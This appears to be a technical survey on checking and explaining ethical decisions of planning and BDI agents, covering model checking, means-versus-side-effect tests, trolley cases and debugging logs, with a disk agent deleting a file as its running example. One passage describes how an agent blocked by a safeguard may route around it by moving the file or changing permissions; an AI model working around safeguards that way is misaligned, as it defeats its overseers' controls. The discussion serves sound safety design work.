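In a third example, a smart home had to evacuate people during a fire at night. Its rules forbade using a harmful effect as a means to a good one. The designers assigned a value of 10 to people being safe and −1 to the lights being on, because lights use electricity. People needed the lights to find their way out, so the rules counted the lights as a harmful means to safety, and the house did not evacuate anyone. Checking that the house always evacuates people in a fire exposes the mistake, which a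 check that it follows its rules would miss because it followed them correctly. The next section examines the distinction between means and side effects on which these rules depend.

*Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) presents a prototype meant to automate more of the modeling. It builds a model from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions and then checks temporal properties. For an avoidance goal, a list of forbidden actions can rule out too much, since deleting paper.tex is harmful in Delete but not in Archive-then-delete.

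### State explosion

Each additional fact that can be true or false can double the number of states, so 20 independent facts allow more than a million states. Having several agents increases the number further, because the model has to include every combination of their positions and goals.

Yang and Holvoet measured the growth for three real warehouse robots that carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station. The robots must keep their batteries at a safe level and stay in safe locations, and any of their actions can fail. The times below include both generating the graph and checking it with NuSMV on a 2020 laptop.

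| Deliveries for each robot | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,338 | 3 minutes 38 seconds |
| 2 | 22,572 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 3 | 45,743 | 7 hours 21 minutes |

In the last row, generating the graph took about 94% of the time, so a faster model checker would hardly help unless the translator also improved.

Yang and Holvoet also offer a faster way to look for errors, which is to check each robot alone with its full list of deliveries, then check all three robots together with every combination of one delivery per robot. For the largest problem, these 11 smaller checks took 25 minutes in total. Any violation found this way is a real error in the specification. But the checks can miss a conflict that arises only when one robot has started its second delivery while another is still on its first, so finding no errors doesn't prove that the specification is safe.

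A designer can also simplify the model by hand. Even if the disk agent treats all files alike, the model needs at least two files to show a plan for one file harming another, as when copying paper.tex to tape overwrites thesis.tex.

### What testing can and cannot replace

A test follows one path through the graph, and even a small plan library can have an enormous number of paths. The tree used earlier to show how summaries grow has two plans for every goal and two subgoals in every plan above the bottom level. Suppose each bottom-level plan is a single action. The table shows the number of ways to achieve the top-level goal, first if actions always work, and then if any action can fail and the agent tries the other plan when one fails.

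| Levels of plans | Plans in the tree | Successful runs if nothing fails | Successful runs if actions can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 352 |
| 3 | 42 | 128 | about 17.5 billion |

The last column grows so quickly because a plan can fail at many points, and each failure can precede any successful run of the alternative. Interleaving several intentions would add more paths. A team could not test 17.5 billion runs, but it could easily test each of the 42 plans at least once. Those tests would find a plan that is always harmful but could miss one that does harm only after a particular earlier failure.

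When two of these paths reach the same state, a model checker examines that state only once, because whatever can happen next is the same for both. This works best if the agent keeps little information about its past. If it records every failed attempt as a belief, fewer paths end up in the same state, and the graph grows.

Testing can examine things that the model leaves out, such as the actual hardware and the timing of real events. Since Dennis and colleagues verified only the satellite's decisions, they still needed separate tests of the whole system. Tests can also check the assumptions behind a proof. For the counterexample t0, t3, t4, a tester could interrupt the tape drive during copying and see whether the backup program reports an error. If the program reports nothing, the agent can lose the file in practice. An error report would rule out only this cause of silent failure, since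 a full or damaged tape might still produce the same false belief.

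## Telling a harmful means from a harmful side effect

A model checker's counterexample shows that a plan brings about a harmful state x, but not whether the plan would have reached its goal without x. If it would not have, x is a means. Otherwise x is a side effect. A designer may be able to remove a side effect with a small change to the plan, but removing a harmful means requires a different plan.

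Philosophers have used this distinction for centuries to judge actions that do both good and harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits Thomas Aquinas with introducing the doctrine, in a discussion of self-defense. In one of its examples, one bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. Another bombs a military target, foreseeing that just as many civilians will die. Under the doctrine, the first attack is wrong but the second can be permissible, because only the first bomber uses the deaths as a means.

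### Testing a plan by changing it

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) turns the distinction into tests that a program can run on a plan. Its planning model includes events, such as a trolley moving along a track, which happen at fixed times if their conditions hold. The designer also gives every fact and action a number, which is negative if the fact or action is bad.

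To find out whether a plan causes a harm, the program leaves out some of the plan's actions and runs the rest. If this makes a later action impossible, the program skips that action too. A plan π passes the **do-no-harm** test if, for every bad fact h that is true at the end of π,

h is also true at the end of every plan obtained by leaving out some of π's actions.

If some omission removes the harm, the plan caused it. An empty plan always passes, since it has no actions to leave out.

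To find out whether a fact m is a means, the program keeps all the actions but deletes the effect m from some of them. The fact m is a **means** to a goal fact g if g is true at the end of π and

there is a set of actions in π such that, once m is deleted from their effects, g is false at the end.

### The switch and the footbridge

The standard examples are two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading toward five people. In the switch case, a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge onto the track, which kills him. People tend to accept pulling the lever and reject pushing the man.

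In Lindner and colleagues' model of the switch case, the agent's only action is to pull the lever. An event then moves the trolley onto the track that the lever selects, and at the next time step the trolley kills whoever is there. If we leave out the pull, the man on the side track survives, so the plan causes his death. But if we keep the pull and delete only his death, the trolley still goes there and the five survive, so his death is a side effect.

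In the footbridge model, the push changes the man's state from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track". The trolley then kills the five if he is still on the bridge. Without the push, he lives, so this plan also causes his death. But if we delete the effect "dead on the track", he stays on the bridge and the five die, so his death is a means to saving them.

The definition has a gap that these cases don't expose. It deletes effects only from the agent's own actions, but in the switch model the trolley's movement causes the death. Suppose the side track looped back toward the five, and the trolley stopped only because it hit the man. The goal would depend on his death, but no action of the agent would have that effect, so his death would count as a side effect. To catch this case, a designer would have to delete effects from events as well.

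### Why the program must try different sets of deletions

Two further examples from Lindner and colleagues show why the program can't delete an effect just once, or everywhere at once.

In one example, an agent wants an object to be visible, so it switches on a lamp and lights a candle. Both actions have the effect "the room is lit". In the other, a light is on at the start and the goal is for it to be on at the end. The agent presses a toggle switch twice. Each press has the effect "the switch is pressed", and an event then turns the light off if it was on, or on if it was off.

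| Where the program deletes the effect | Lamp and candle: is the object visible? | Two presses: is the light on at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | yes | yes |
| one action | yes | no |
| both actions | no | yes |

Deletion shows that light is a means in the lamp and candle example only when the program deletes both effects, and in the switch example only when it deletes just one. The program therefore has to try deleting the effect from every possible set of the actions that have it.

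The switch example also shows that an effect can be judged a means even when the goal could be reached without it. The light would have been on if the agent had never touched the switch. The second press was necessary only because the agent had made the first. If a harmful effect occurs several times in a plan, it makes sense to try deleting every occurrence first, in case the agent could have reached the goal without the harm.

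### Principles as checks on plans

Lindner and colleagues use these tests to write several ethical principles as checks that a plan passes or fails.

| Principle | A plan passes if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| deontological | none of its actions is bad in itself | polynomial time |
| do-no-harm | it causes none of the harm in the final state | co-NP-complete |
| do-no-instrumental-harm | no harm in the final state is a means to a goal | co-NP-complete |
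| double effect | it meets the five conditions below | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | no other plan would avoid any of the harm in the final state | PSPACE-complete |
| utilitarian | its final state is among the best reachable | PSPACE-complete |

A plan passes the double-effect check if it passes both the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm checks, at least one of its goals is good, none is bad, and the values of all the facts in its final state sum to more than zero.

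Pulling the lever passes this check, but pushing the man fails it for two reasons. The model marks pushing as bad in itself, and the man's death is a means to the goal. Both actions fail the do-no-harm principle. The Asimovian principle, named after Asimov's law that a robot must neither harm people nor let them come to harm through inaction, rejects every option in both cases, because whatever the bystander does, someone dies whom another choice would have saved.

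For a co-NP-complete check, a program can quickly confirm that a plan fails if it is given the right set of omissions or deletions, but no known method can always quickly find such a set or rule one out. The proof for do-no-harm uses the same kind of logic puzzle as the earlier result on scheduling goal-plan trees. Leaving out an action makes a variable false, and the agent can avoid the harm only if some choice of values satisfies the puzzle's formula. The Asimovian and utilitarian checks are as hard as planning because they cover everything the agent could have done instead.

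The means test will often be easier than this suggests. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million shortened versions, and checking do-no-harm may require trying them all. The means test only has to vary the actions that produce one effect, so if only one step deletes paper.tex, there is only one variation to try.

A plan can pass do-no-harm but fail do-no-instrumental-harm, even though the second principle is meant to be more lenient. This happens when the harm would have occurred anyway, but the goal depends on it happening early. Do-no-harm also works poorly for the disk that is certain to fail tonight. If the agent deletes paper.tex this afternoon, the plan passes, because the file will be gone by the end whichever actions we leave out.

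### How the model changes the answer

Whether the loss of paper.tex is a means or a side effect depends on how the designer describes deletion. Suppose the model has no tape, so that removing the file from the disk loses it. The designer could describe the Delete plan's one action in two ways:

- *Separate effects*: deleting the file makes "paper.tex is gone" and "disk use is below 90%" true.
- *Chain*: deleting the file makes "paper.tex is gone" true, and disk use then falls because the file is gone.

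If the model lists the action's effects separately, the program can remove "paper.tex is gone" and the disk still has room, so the loss is a side effect. If the model chains them, so that the disk has room because the file is gone, removing that effect leaves the disk full, so the loss is a means. Only the means test depends on how an action's effects relate to each other. The do-no-harm test removes whole actions, and both models give the same outcomes with and without the file deletion, so its answer is the same for both.

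The chain is closer to how a disk works, but designers usually list each effect separately, as Weld and Etzioni required. Listing effects separately makes losses easier to detect, but it hides the dependence of one effect on another that would show that a harm is a means.

A better model includes the tape and distinguishes "paper.tex is off the disk" from "paper.tex is lost". Removing the file from the disk frees the space, and loses the file if there is no tape copy.

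| Model of deletion | Effect the program deletes | Is there room on the disk? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate effects | the file is gone | yes | side effect |
| chain | the file is gone | no | means |
| chain with tape | the file is off the disk | no | means |
| chain with tape | the file is lost | yes | side effect |

The last two rows describe Delete most accurately. The plan works only if the file leaves the disk, but it doesn't require anyone to lose the paper, as Archive-then-delete shows. The simple chain produced a different verdict because it represented these two outcomes as one fact.

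The footbridge model has the same weakness, since it treats the man's position and his death as a single fact, "dead on the track". If the designer separated the two, the trolley would stop because he was on the track. The program could then delete his death without endangering the five, and pushing him would no longer count as using his death as a means.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to what the agent needs that it seems wrong to call them side effects, but there is no generally accepted way to say how close is too close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Warren Quinn, which asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to further its purpose, and whether the victim comes to harm at least partly as a result. The harm itself doesn't have to be useful to the agent, so on this view it makes no difference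 whether the model separates the man's death from his position.

The designer's opinion of the harm could also influence the model. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. A designer who writes the model after an accident may therefore be inclined to represent the harm as a means. It would be safer to write the model beforehand, or to try several reasonable models and trust the verdict only if they agree.

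### When a side effect is still a violation

Delete can pass the double-effect check if its effects are separate. As before, freeing the disk scores 10 and losing paper.tex scores −6. Everything else scores zero, including the act of deleting a file. The goal is good, the loss is not a means, and the final state scores 4. The agent could have used Compress and lost nothing, but none of the five conditions requires comparing the plan with its alternatives.

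Traditional versions of the doctrine are stricter. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, for example, requires an agent to achieve the good effect without the bad one if possible. Even with that condition, the check could allow an agent to lose the file when no harmless plan existed. An avoidance goal never to lose paper.tex forbids the loss whether it is a means or a side effect, though the distinction can help explain how a plan violated that goal.

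### Harm that a later step repairs

Both tests check only the final state, so they miss a harm that is repaired before the plan ends. For example, a plan that makes salaries.txt public and then private again passes do-no-harm, but the dont-disturb constraint defined earlier would reject it.

However, do-no-harm rules out the plan that dont-disturb allowed earlier, in which the agent makes a public file private and then public again. The plan fails because the file would have stayed private without the last action.

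Lindner and colleagues suggest catching temporary harm by adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true, such as "salaries.txt has been public". The first plan then fails do-no-harm. But the means test can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the agent made the file public so that an outside auditor could download it. The download depends on the file being public at that moment, not on the added fact. The program can delete that fact without affecting the goal, so it classifies the exposure as a side effect even though the plan relied on it. To fix this, the designer would have to make the download depend on the added fact too.

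### Following the causal chain instead

The counterfactual tests can also miss a cause when something else would have produced the same harm. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) gives the example of Suzy, who breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands by, ready to break it if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without her throw, so a simple counterfactual test doesn't count her throw as a cause. Testing the omission of several actions together helps if both throws are part of the same agent's plan, but not if Billy is a separate agent. Similarly, an agent that deletes paper.tex passes do-no-harm if another program would have deleted the file an hour later.

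Berreby and colleagues therefore trace causes through the events that actually happened. An event causes the facts it makes true, and a fact causes an event if the event occurs and the fact is one of its preconditions. These links form chains, so Suzy's throw causes the bottle to break, regardless of what Billy would have done. Saving people means that something did not happen, so they add a rule for prevention. One event prevents a second if it breaks the chain leading to the second event, everything else the second event needed was in place, and the second event never occurs.

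An action is impermissible if it leads to a bad event that causes a good event or prevents a bad one. Similar rules cover good events that the action prevents. In the footbridge model, the crash that kills the man also stops the train before it reaches the five people, so pushing him is impermissible. Pulling the lever is allowed.

These rules apply to whole events, and an event is bad if it takes away something the designer has marked as a right. The rules also count every event as a consequence of itself. If the designer marked both the file's existence and free disk space as rights, deletion would be both bad and good, and it would fail the means rule even if its effects were separate. This makes the verdict less dependent on the model, but a doctor's injection that relieved pain and also hastened death would fail for the same reason, although it is a standard example of a harmful side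 effect.

### Removing the victim from the model

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) treats a harm as a means if the plan would fail without the people and things involved in the harm. If the man on the side track weren't there, diverting the trolley would still save the others, so his death is a side effect. If there were no man on the bridge, nothing would stop the trolley, so his death is a means. This test is close to Quinn's proposal and gives the same answer whether or not the model separates the man's position from his death.

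The test works poorly when the harm and the goal involve the same object. If we remove paper.tex from the disk model, deleting it can no longer free space, so the loss counts as a means even when Delete has separate effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is imperfect and point out this problem.

They also sketch a simpler version for planners, in which one effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action produces the other effect. Lindner and colleagues object that different actions may serve different parts of the goal. For example, copying paper.tex requires the file to be on the disk. If the agent then prints an unrelated letter, the file's presence on the disk counts as a means to printing the letter. And in a plan with one action, such as Delete, nothing can count as a means.

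Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a plan's effects aren't enough to determine whether it satisfies the doctrine of double effect. Two self-driving cars may both hit a dog to avoid a person, but if one has learned to like killing dogs, only the other satisfies the doctrine. Checking whether an agent satisfies it therefore requires access to the agent's intentions. This check is easier for the agents considered here than for a system whose workings nobody can inspect, because a BDI agent or a planner stores its goals explicitly.

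### Finding the agent's reasons

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose that an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intended to collect the money. He would still want to start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

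Suppose paper.tex would be gone even if the agent did nothing. If losing the file and freeing the disk are separate effects of deletion in the agent's model, doing nothing would leave the disk full. The agent would still have a reason to delete the file, so the loss wasn't intended. If the model instead has a chain in which losing the file frees the disk, doing nothing would free it too. The agent would then have no reason to delete the file, so the loss was intended.

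The answer still depends on the model, but Ward and colleagues specify that it should be the agent's, because intention depends on what the agent believes. To explain why a planner chose Delete, we should therefore use the action model it planned with. That model may be wrong about whether the agent could have freed the disk without losing the file, so a designer looking for a repair needs an accurate model of the disk.

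Ward and colleagues also define intention by behavior alone. An investigator can change the agent's surroundings and observe whether its choice changes, so this definition applies even to a system with no readable plan. It matches the belief-based definition only if the agent responds optimally to such changes and adapts only when it benefits.

### Generating plans that pass

Generating a harmless plan would be more useful than rejecting harmful ones afterward. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) adapts A*, a standard search algorithm, to find plans that pass do-no-harm. The search penalizes a partial plan for each harmful fact that leaving out actions would have avoided, so that it explores less harmful plans sooner. It can't discard a partial plan that has caused harm, because a later action may undo the harm.

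To calculate the penalty, the program must check every shortened version of the partial plan. Benninger saves time by storing the state that each version reaches and updating it when the search adds an action, but the number of versions still doubles with every action. The penalties may also cause the search to return a suboptimal plan.

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) avoids this growth by using a simpler definition of cause. A plan causes a harm if a bad fact is true at the end and one of the plan's actions has that fact as an effect. The paper's program adds a marker for each bad fact, such as "the agent lost paper.tex". Any action that makes the fact true switches the marker on, and any action that makes it false switches the marker off. The new goal requires each bad fact to be false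 or its marker to be off at the end. An ordinary planner can then find a plan that meets this requirement, such as Archive-then-delete.

This works only if the actions list the harm directly. In Lindner and colleagues' switch model, the lever only changes the trolley's route and the trolley kills the man, so the marker would stay off and the plan would pass. Krarup and colleagues' version has no separate events and lists the man's death as an effect of pulling the lever. They leave more complicated principles to future work, and neither their method nor Benninger's generates plans that avoid only harm used as a means.

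Someone also has to decide which facts are bad. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype in which a language model drafts specific rules from broad principles such as privacy. The user reviews and ranks the rules before giving them to a planner.

### Using the distinction to repair a plan

If the harm is a side effect, the designer can first try to keep the plan and prevent the harm. For Delete, this means adding a step that copies paper.tex to tape. If the harm is a means, preventing it will stop the plan from working, so the designer should look for another way to reach the goal. Suppose the owner requires paper.tex to stay on the disk. Copying it to tape no longer helps, because Delete works by removing it from the disk. The designer can use Compress instead.

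An agent can't always avoid a side effect. In the switch case, the man's death is a side effect, but the bystander can't save the five without causing it. The means test deletes an effect from the model without checking whether any real action could prevent it. If the tape drive is broken and Compress is unavailable, the loss of paper.tex is still a side effect of Delete, but the agent can't free the disk without losing the file. The designer has to run a planner with the harm forbidden to find out whether a repair exists.

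The distinction also helps a designer predict how the agent will respond to a safeguard. An automatic backup prevents the loss of paper.tex without blocking Delete, so the agent has no reason to interfere with it. But if the designer makes the file impossible to delete, the plan fails and the agent still has the disk-space goal. A BDI agent may then try its other plans, and a planner may search for another way to get the file off the disk, such as moving it or changing its permissions. So when the harm is a means, the designer has to check whether the agent can get around the safeguard.

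## Tracing why the agent chose the harmful plan

Suppose the disk agent has run Delete and paper.tex is gone. Why the agent chose Delete depends on its goals and beliefs at the time and on the plans it could choose from. A program can log all of these while a BDI agent runs and use the log to answer questions afterward. The tests in the previous section can establish whether the loss was a means or a side effect, and the plan-space methods can establish whether any other plan would have kept the file, but neither explains the agent's choice.

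### Desires, beliefs and valuings

People usually explain their actions by giving reasons, which the psychologist Bertram Malle sorts into desires, beliefs and valuings. A valuing is a positive or negative attitude toward an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, explain a BDI agent's actions in the same terms. Their program starts from an action in the goal-plan tree and collects three kinds of factor:

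- *Desires* are the goals above the action. The program omits a goal if the agent reached it by choosing among options, because the chosen option is more informative. "I wanted coffee from the shop" already implies "I wanted coffee".
- *Beliefs* are the preconditions of the action and of earlier actions, the conditions that made the chosen options available, and the unmet conditions that ruled out other options.
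- *Valuings* are preferences for the chosen option over others that were available.

Suppose Delete requires a large file on the disk, Archive-then-delete also requires a working tape drive, and Compress requires a compression program. The tape drive is broken, but the compression program is installed. The explanation for deleting paper.tex then has five factors.

| Factor | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|
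| the agent wanted to free the disk by deleting a file | desire | the option above the action |
| paper.tex was on the disk | belief | the action's precondition |
| the disk held a large file | belief | the context of Delete |
| the tape drive was not working | belief | the unmet context of Archive-then-delete |
| the agent preferred Delete to Compress | valuing | Compress was available |

If the designer has annotated the plans with properties such as speed and ranked those properties, the program can also give the reason for the preference. But if the interpreter took the first applicable plan, reporting a preference is misleading, because the agent never compared the plans. A later version of the scheme lets the designer mark a choice as ordered. The explanation then has no valuings for that choice and cites only the unmet conditions of options earlier in the order. If Delete comes first,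 the explanation doesn't mention Compress.

The explanation also leaves out the goal of never losing paper.tex, because the program collects only goals above the action. The five factors would be the same if the agent had never had that goal, so someone has to ask about it separately.

Winikoff and colleagues' full scheme adds two more kinds of factor. The agent may have done something so that it could do something else later, or it may have tried another option that failed. If the agent had tried Compress first and the program had crashed, the explanation would include that failed attempt.

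Two surveys tested which explanations people prefer. In the first, 109 people ranked five explanations of how an agent got its coffee. They preferred explanations that combined valuings with beliefs or gave a specific valuing, such as the coffee being better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. Explanations with only beliefs, or with a goal and the beliefs that enabled the choice, ranked lower. In the second survey, about a software personal assistant, people preferred explanations with valuings, beliefs and desires, and the presence of valuings had the strongest association with a high ranking. They did not prefer explanations that described how one action prepared for another. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, also found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short.

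These results make the problem with valuings more serious, because valuings are the factor people like best and also the one most likely to be spurious when the agent just took the first plan that fit.

### Why this plan and not another

Someone who asks why the agent deleted a file often wants to know why it did that instead of something else. Researchers call the alternative the foil. In the 2026 paper that the first section's coffee tree comes from, Winikoff uses the foil to filter the explanation. The program keeps the factors from the point where the paths to the two actions separate. It leaves out goals and conditions above both actions in the tree, because they don't help explain the difference. It also leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions, because the person would presumably have asked about an earlier action if it had been surprising.

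Suppose the coffee agent gets its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. The full explanation for getting its own card has six factors, including Ann's absence from her office and a preference for the kitchen over the shop. The explanation for getting its own card *instead of a colleague's* has only two: the agent had a card, and it preferred to use its own.

The explanation of why the disk agent deleted paper.tex instead of compressing it includes all five factors in the table above. The two plans separate at the top of the tree, so the filter has no factors above that point to leave out. The filter would help more if freeing the disk were one step in a long maintenance plan.

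If the person doesn't name a foil, the program combines the explanations for every valid foil. A foil is valid if the agent didn't do it and some choice in the tree had one option that could have started with the foil and another that could have started with the actual action.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and compared full explanations with contrastive ones. Once the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same, however long the full one became.

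In an experiment, people read six scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. The participants received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Winikoff analyzed 104 of 161 responses, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

- *Preference*: shown both kinds of explanation, participants preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two. There was no significant preference in the other two.
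- *Trust*: on a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot and the drone was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, and 3.33 and 3.5 with none. With full explanations, the medians were 3.0 and 3.17, though the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which system. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation.
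- *Confidence that the system acted correctly*: in two scenarios, people who received full explanations were significantly less confident than people who received none.

Contrastive explanations also made people feel they understood the system better, but in only one of six scenarios, which could easily be chance. In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, the filter probably removed what some readers wanted to know. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the program used tossing the pancake as the foil, so it left out the fact that the first side was ready.

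In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari look for the moment when the foil, the alternative to what the agent did, became impossible. Their method finds the plan behind the actual action and the most similar plan that contains the foil. It lists the preconditions that only the foil's plan has, then searches the log for the last event that made each one false. In their example, a household robot orders beer instead of getting it from the fridge, and the method returns the moment when the robot perceived that the fridge had none.

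This method works for the disk agent if the owner asks why it didn't copy paper.tex to tape, because the log records when the drive broke. But the method assumes that an unmet precondition blocked the foil, so it doesn't work if the owner asks why the agent didn't use Compress, which was available but which the agent didn't choose.

### Asking questions about a program's run

Programmers often need a chain of causes rather than a single explanation. The Whyline tool lets them select something a program did or failed to do and ask why. *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) reports that it cut debugging time by a factor of eight for programmers using Alice, a teaching language. In Java, novices with the tool were about twice as fast as more experienced programmers without it. *Debugging is explaining* (Hindriks, 2012) proposed a similar approach for agent programs,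 and Winikoff developed formal definitions for AgentSpeak.

When a programmer asks why an event happened, Winikoff's tool returns the nearest earlier point where a different choice would have prevented it. The programmer can then ask why the agent made the choice it did.

| Question | What the tool looks for |
|---|---|
| Why did the agent do this? | the event that triggered the plan, the context that held, why the agent didn't use earlier plans in the library, and why the plan's previous steps succeeded |
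| Why didn't it do that? | whether the plan containing the step was inapplicable, failed too soon, or lost out to another plan that succeeded |
| Why did it believe this? | the step that made the belief true, or the fact that it was true from the start |
| Why didn't it believe that? | the step that made it false, or a step that would have made it true but never ran |

In Winikoff's example, a robot delivers colored blocks in a fixed order. It tries to pick up a blue block, b2, while already holding another, and fails. The programmer asks why it tried, and learns that the plan's context included "not holding b2". The programmer then asks why the robot believed this, and learns that it had been true since the start of the run. Since the belief was correct, the programmer realizes that the fault is in the plan's condition, which should have been "not holding any block".

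The disk agent could have the same kind of fault. Suppose the context of Delete is meant to require a backup of the file being deleted but tests only whether the tape holds *some* file. The agent may then delete paper.tex because thesis.tex is on the tape. A programmer who asked why the context held would find the backup of thesis.tex, which exists but is irrelevant to whether paper.tex was backed up.

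Winikoff implemented the tool but demonstrated it only on this example, so the Whyline figures suggest what it could achieve rather than measure it.

### Recording a run without changing it

A programmer can't always reproduce a failure by running the agent again, because the environment may behave differently and the agent may make random choices. The fault may also lie far back in the run. In *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker cite earlier work in which the most common failure was that the agent didn't select the right action, and the cause lay in a much earlier state. They therefore record the whole run so that a programmer can step backward through it.

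Recording can slow the agent down enough to change its behavior. Koeman and colleagues measured this with four agents playing a fast-moving computer game. The table gives totals for all four, averaged over ten one-minute runs.

| What the log stores | Decision cycles in a minute | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3,256 | – |
| incoming events | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| events and changes to the agent's state | 2,974 | 16 MB |
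| events, changes and source-code locations | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| the full state every time | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Storing only the incoming events takes the least space, but the programmer has to rerun the agent to reconstruct its state, which may not work if the agent made random choices. Storing the changes to its state avoids this and slows the agent by only about 10%, while similar tools for general-purpose languages slow programs by factors of 2 to 300. Logging changes slows a BDI agent less because the log only has to include the agent's high-level decisions, not every operation of the underlying program.

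Koeman and colleagues also point out that some changes don't come from any line of the agent's program. For example, the interpreter automatically removes a goal when the agent achieves it. A log of the program's instructions would not include this removal, so the recorder has to be part of the interpreter. This matters for one of the five faults below.

### Comparing two accounts of the same run

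The owner may be surprised because they understand the agent's plans or surroundings differently from the agent. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) represents this difference as two traces, one from the agent and one that the other participant expects. The participants question each other about actions, plans and beliefs until they find where the traces diverge.

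In one example, the person expects a rover to drive from a waypoint to a sampling site. The person and the rover agree that it was at the waypoint and had the goal of reaching the site, but disagree about whether the terrain was safe. The dialogue ends when the rover reports that it perceived unsafe terrain. In another example, a robot inspects barrels when the person expected it to inspect a wall. Both plans were applicable, but the person was wrong about which took priority. The owner of the disk agent might likewise find that Delete came before Archive-then-delete in the library.

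Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends. If the two traces contain different actions, some dialogue will trace the difference to an observation, a missing plan or the order of plans. The number of moves grows at most in proportion to the product of the number of plans, the number of conditions per plan and the length of the run.

The guarantee assumes that both participants know exactly how the language executes plans, and in the published examples both were programs. A human owner may forget a belief or misapply a rule. The participants also find only one disagreement per dialogue, so they may need several dialogues. The simplified language has no separate way to represent goals, so a designer would have to represent the avoidance goal as a belief.

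### Answers that cite a broken rule

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that can refer to its avoidance goals directly. Its rules are temporal formulas with priorities, and success on a lower-priority rule never justifies breaking a higher one. In one example, a shopping robot should leave with both a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. A higher-priority rule forbids leaving with anything it hasn't bought, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch behind.

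When someone asks the robot why it didn't take everything, the program constructs an alternative run in which it did. The robot replies that this would have broken a more important rule. If questioned further, it describes the alternative, in which it buys the watch and steals the glasses, and identifies the rule against stealing as the one it would have broken. If an alternative was impossible or equally good, it reports that instead.

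In a study, 89 people read five transcripts and rated them. They found these answers easier to understand than two simpler versions, one that said only that more important rules existed, without naming them, and one that put nearly raw formulas into sentences. They also felt they better understood how the robot made decisions. Trust was significantly higher with these answers than with the formulas, but not significantly higher than with the vague answers (p = 0.06).

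However, the program assumes that the agent chose the best possible run under its rules. An agent that took the first plan in its library never compared the possible runs. A program could still compare them afterward, but the comparison would be a justification for the choice rather than its cause. It might not even justify choosing Delete, since Compress would have satisfied both goals.

### Five faults that produce the same loss

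The owner sees only that the agent deleted the file. The log can help distinguish five possible faults, each of which needs a different repair.

| Fault | Question to ask | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| the agent never stored the avoidance goal | Did it ever adopt a goal about losing files? | no such goal anywhere in the log |
| it stored the goal as one to *achieve* "not lost" | When did the goal end, and how? | the agent dropped it as achieved before the deletion |
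| the action model lacked the harmful effect | What does the model predict from the true facts? | the prediction leaves out the loss |
| a belief was false | Why did the agent believe there was a backup? | the log contains the belief, but the tape doesn't contain the file |
| the agent knew of the conflict and ranked the disk higher | What did it compare before acting? | a predicted loss and the deciding ranks or scores, logged before the deletion |

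The first two faults look the same at the moment of deletion because the agent has no active goal about paper.tex in either case. To tell them apart, the investigator has to search the log from the start. If the agent adopted the goal and dropped it almost immediately, it probably treated "paper.tex is not lost" as something to achieve and considered it done because it was already true.

To confirm this, the log must also record how the goal ended. Archibald and colleagues point out that the standard rules of the BDI language CAN can remove an intention in the same way whether it succeeded or failed. They give each task a status of pending, active, success or failure. If the status was "success" before the deletion, that is evidence for the second fault. A "failure" could mean that the interpreter gave up because the goal had no plan, which needs a different repair.

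A missing effect and a false belief can also look alike, since both lead the agent to predict that the file will be safe. The investigator can tell them apart by correcting the logged beliefs and rerunning the prediction. Suppose the agent believed paper.tex was on tape, but the tape was blank. After that belief is corrected, the model predicts the loss, so the error was in the belief. In the earlier example, copying paper.tex to tape overwrote thesis.tex. All the agent's beliefs were true, but the model still predicted that thesis.tex was safe, so the error was in the model.

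The agent's log records what the agent believed, not what was on the tape, so the investigator needs the tape itself or a separate record to prove that a belief was false. The log can still show where the belief came from, such as a copy command that finished without an error.

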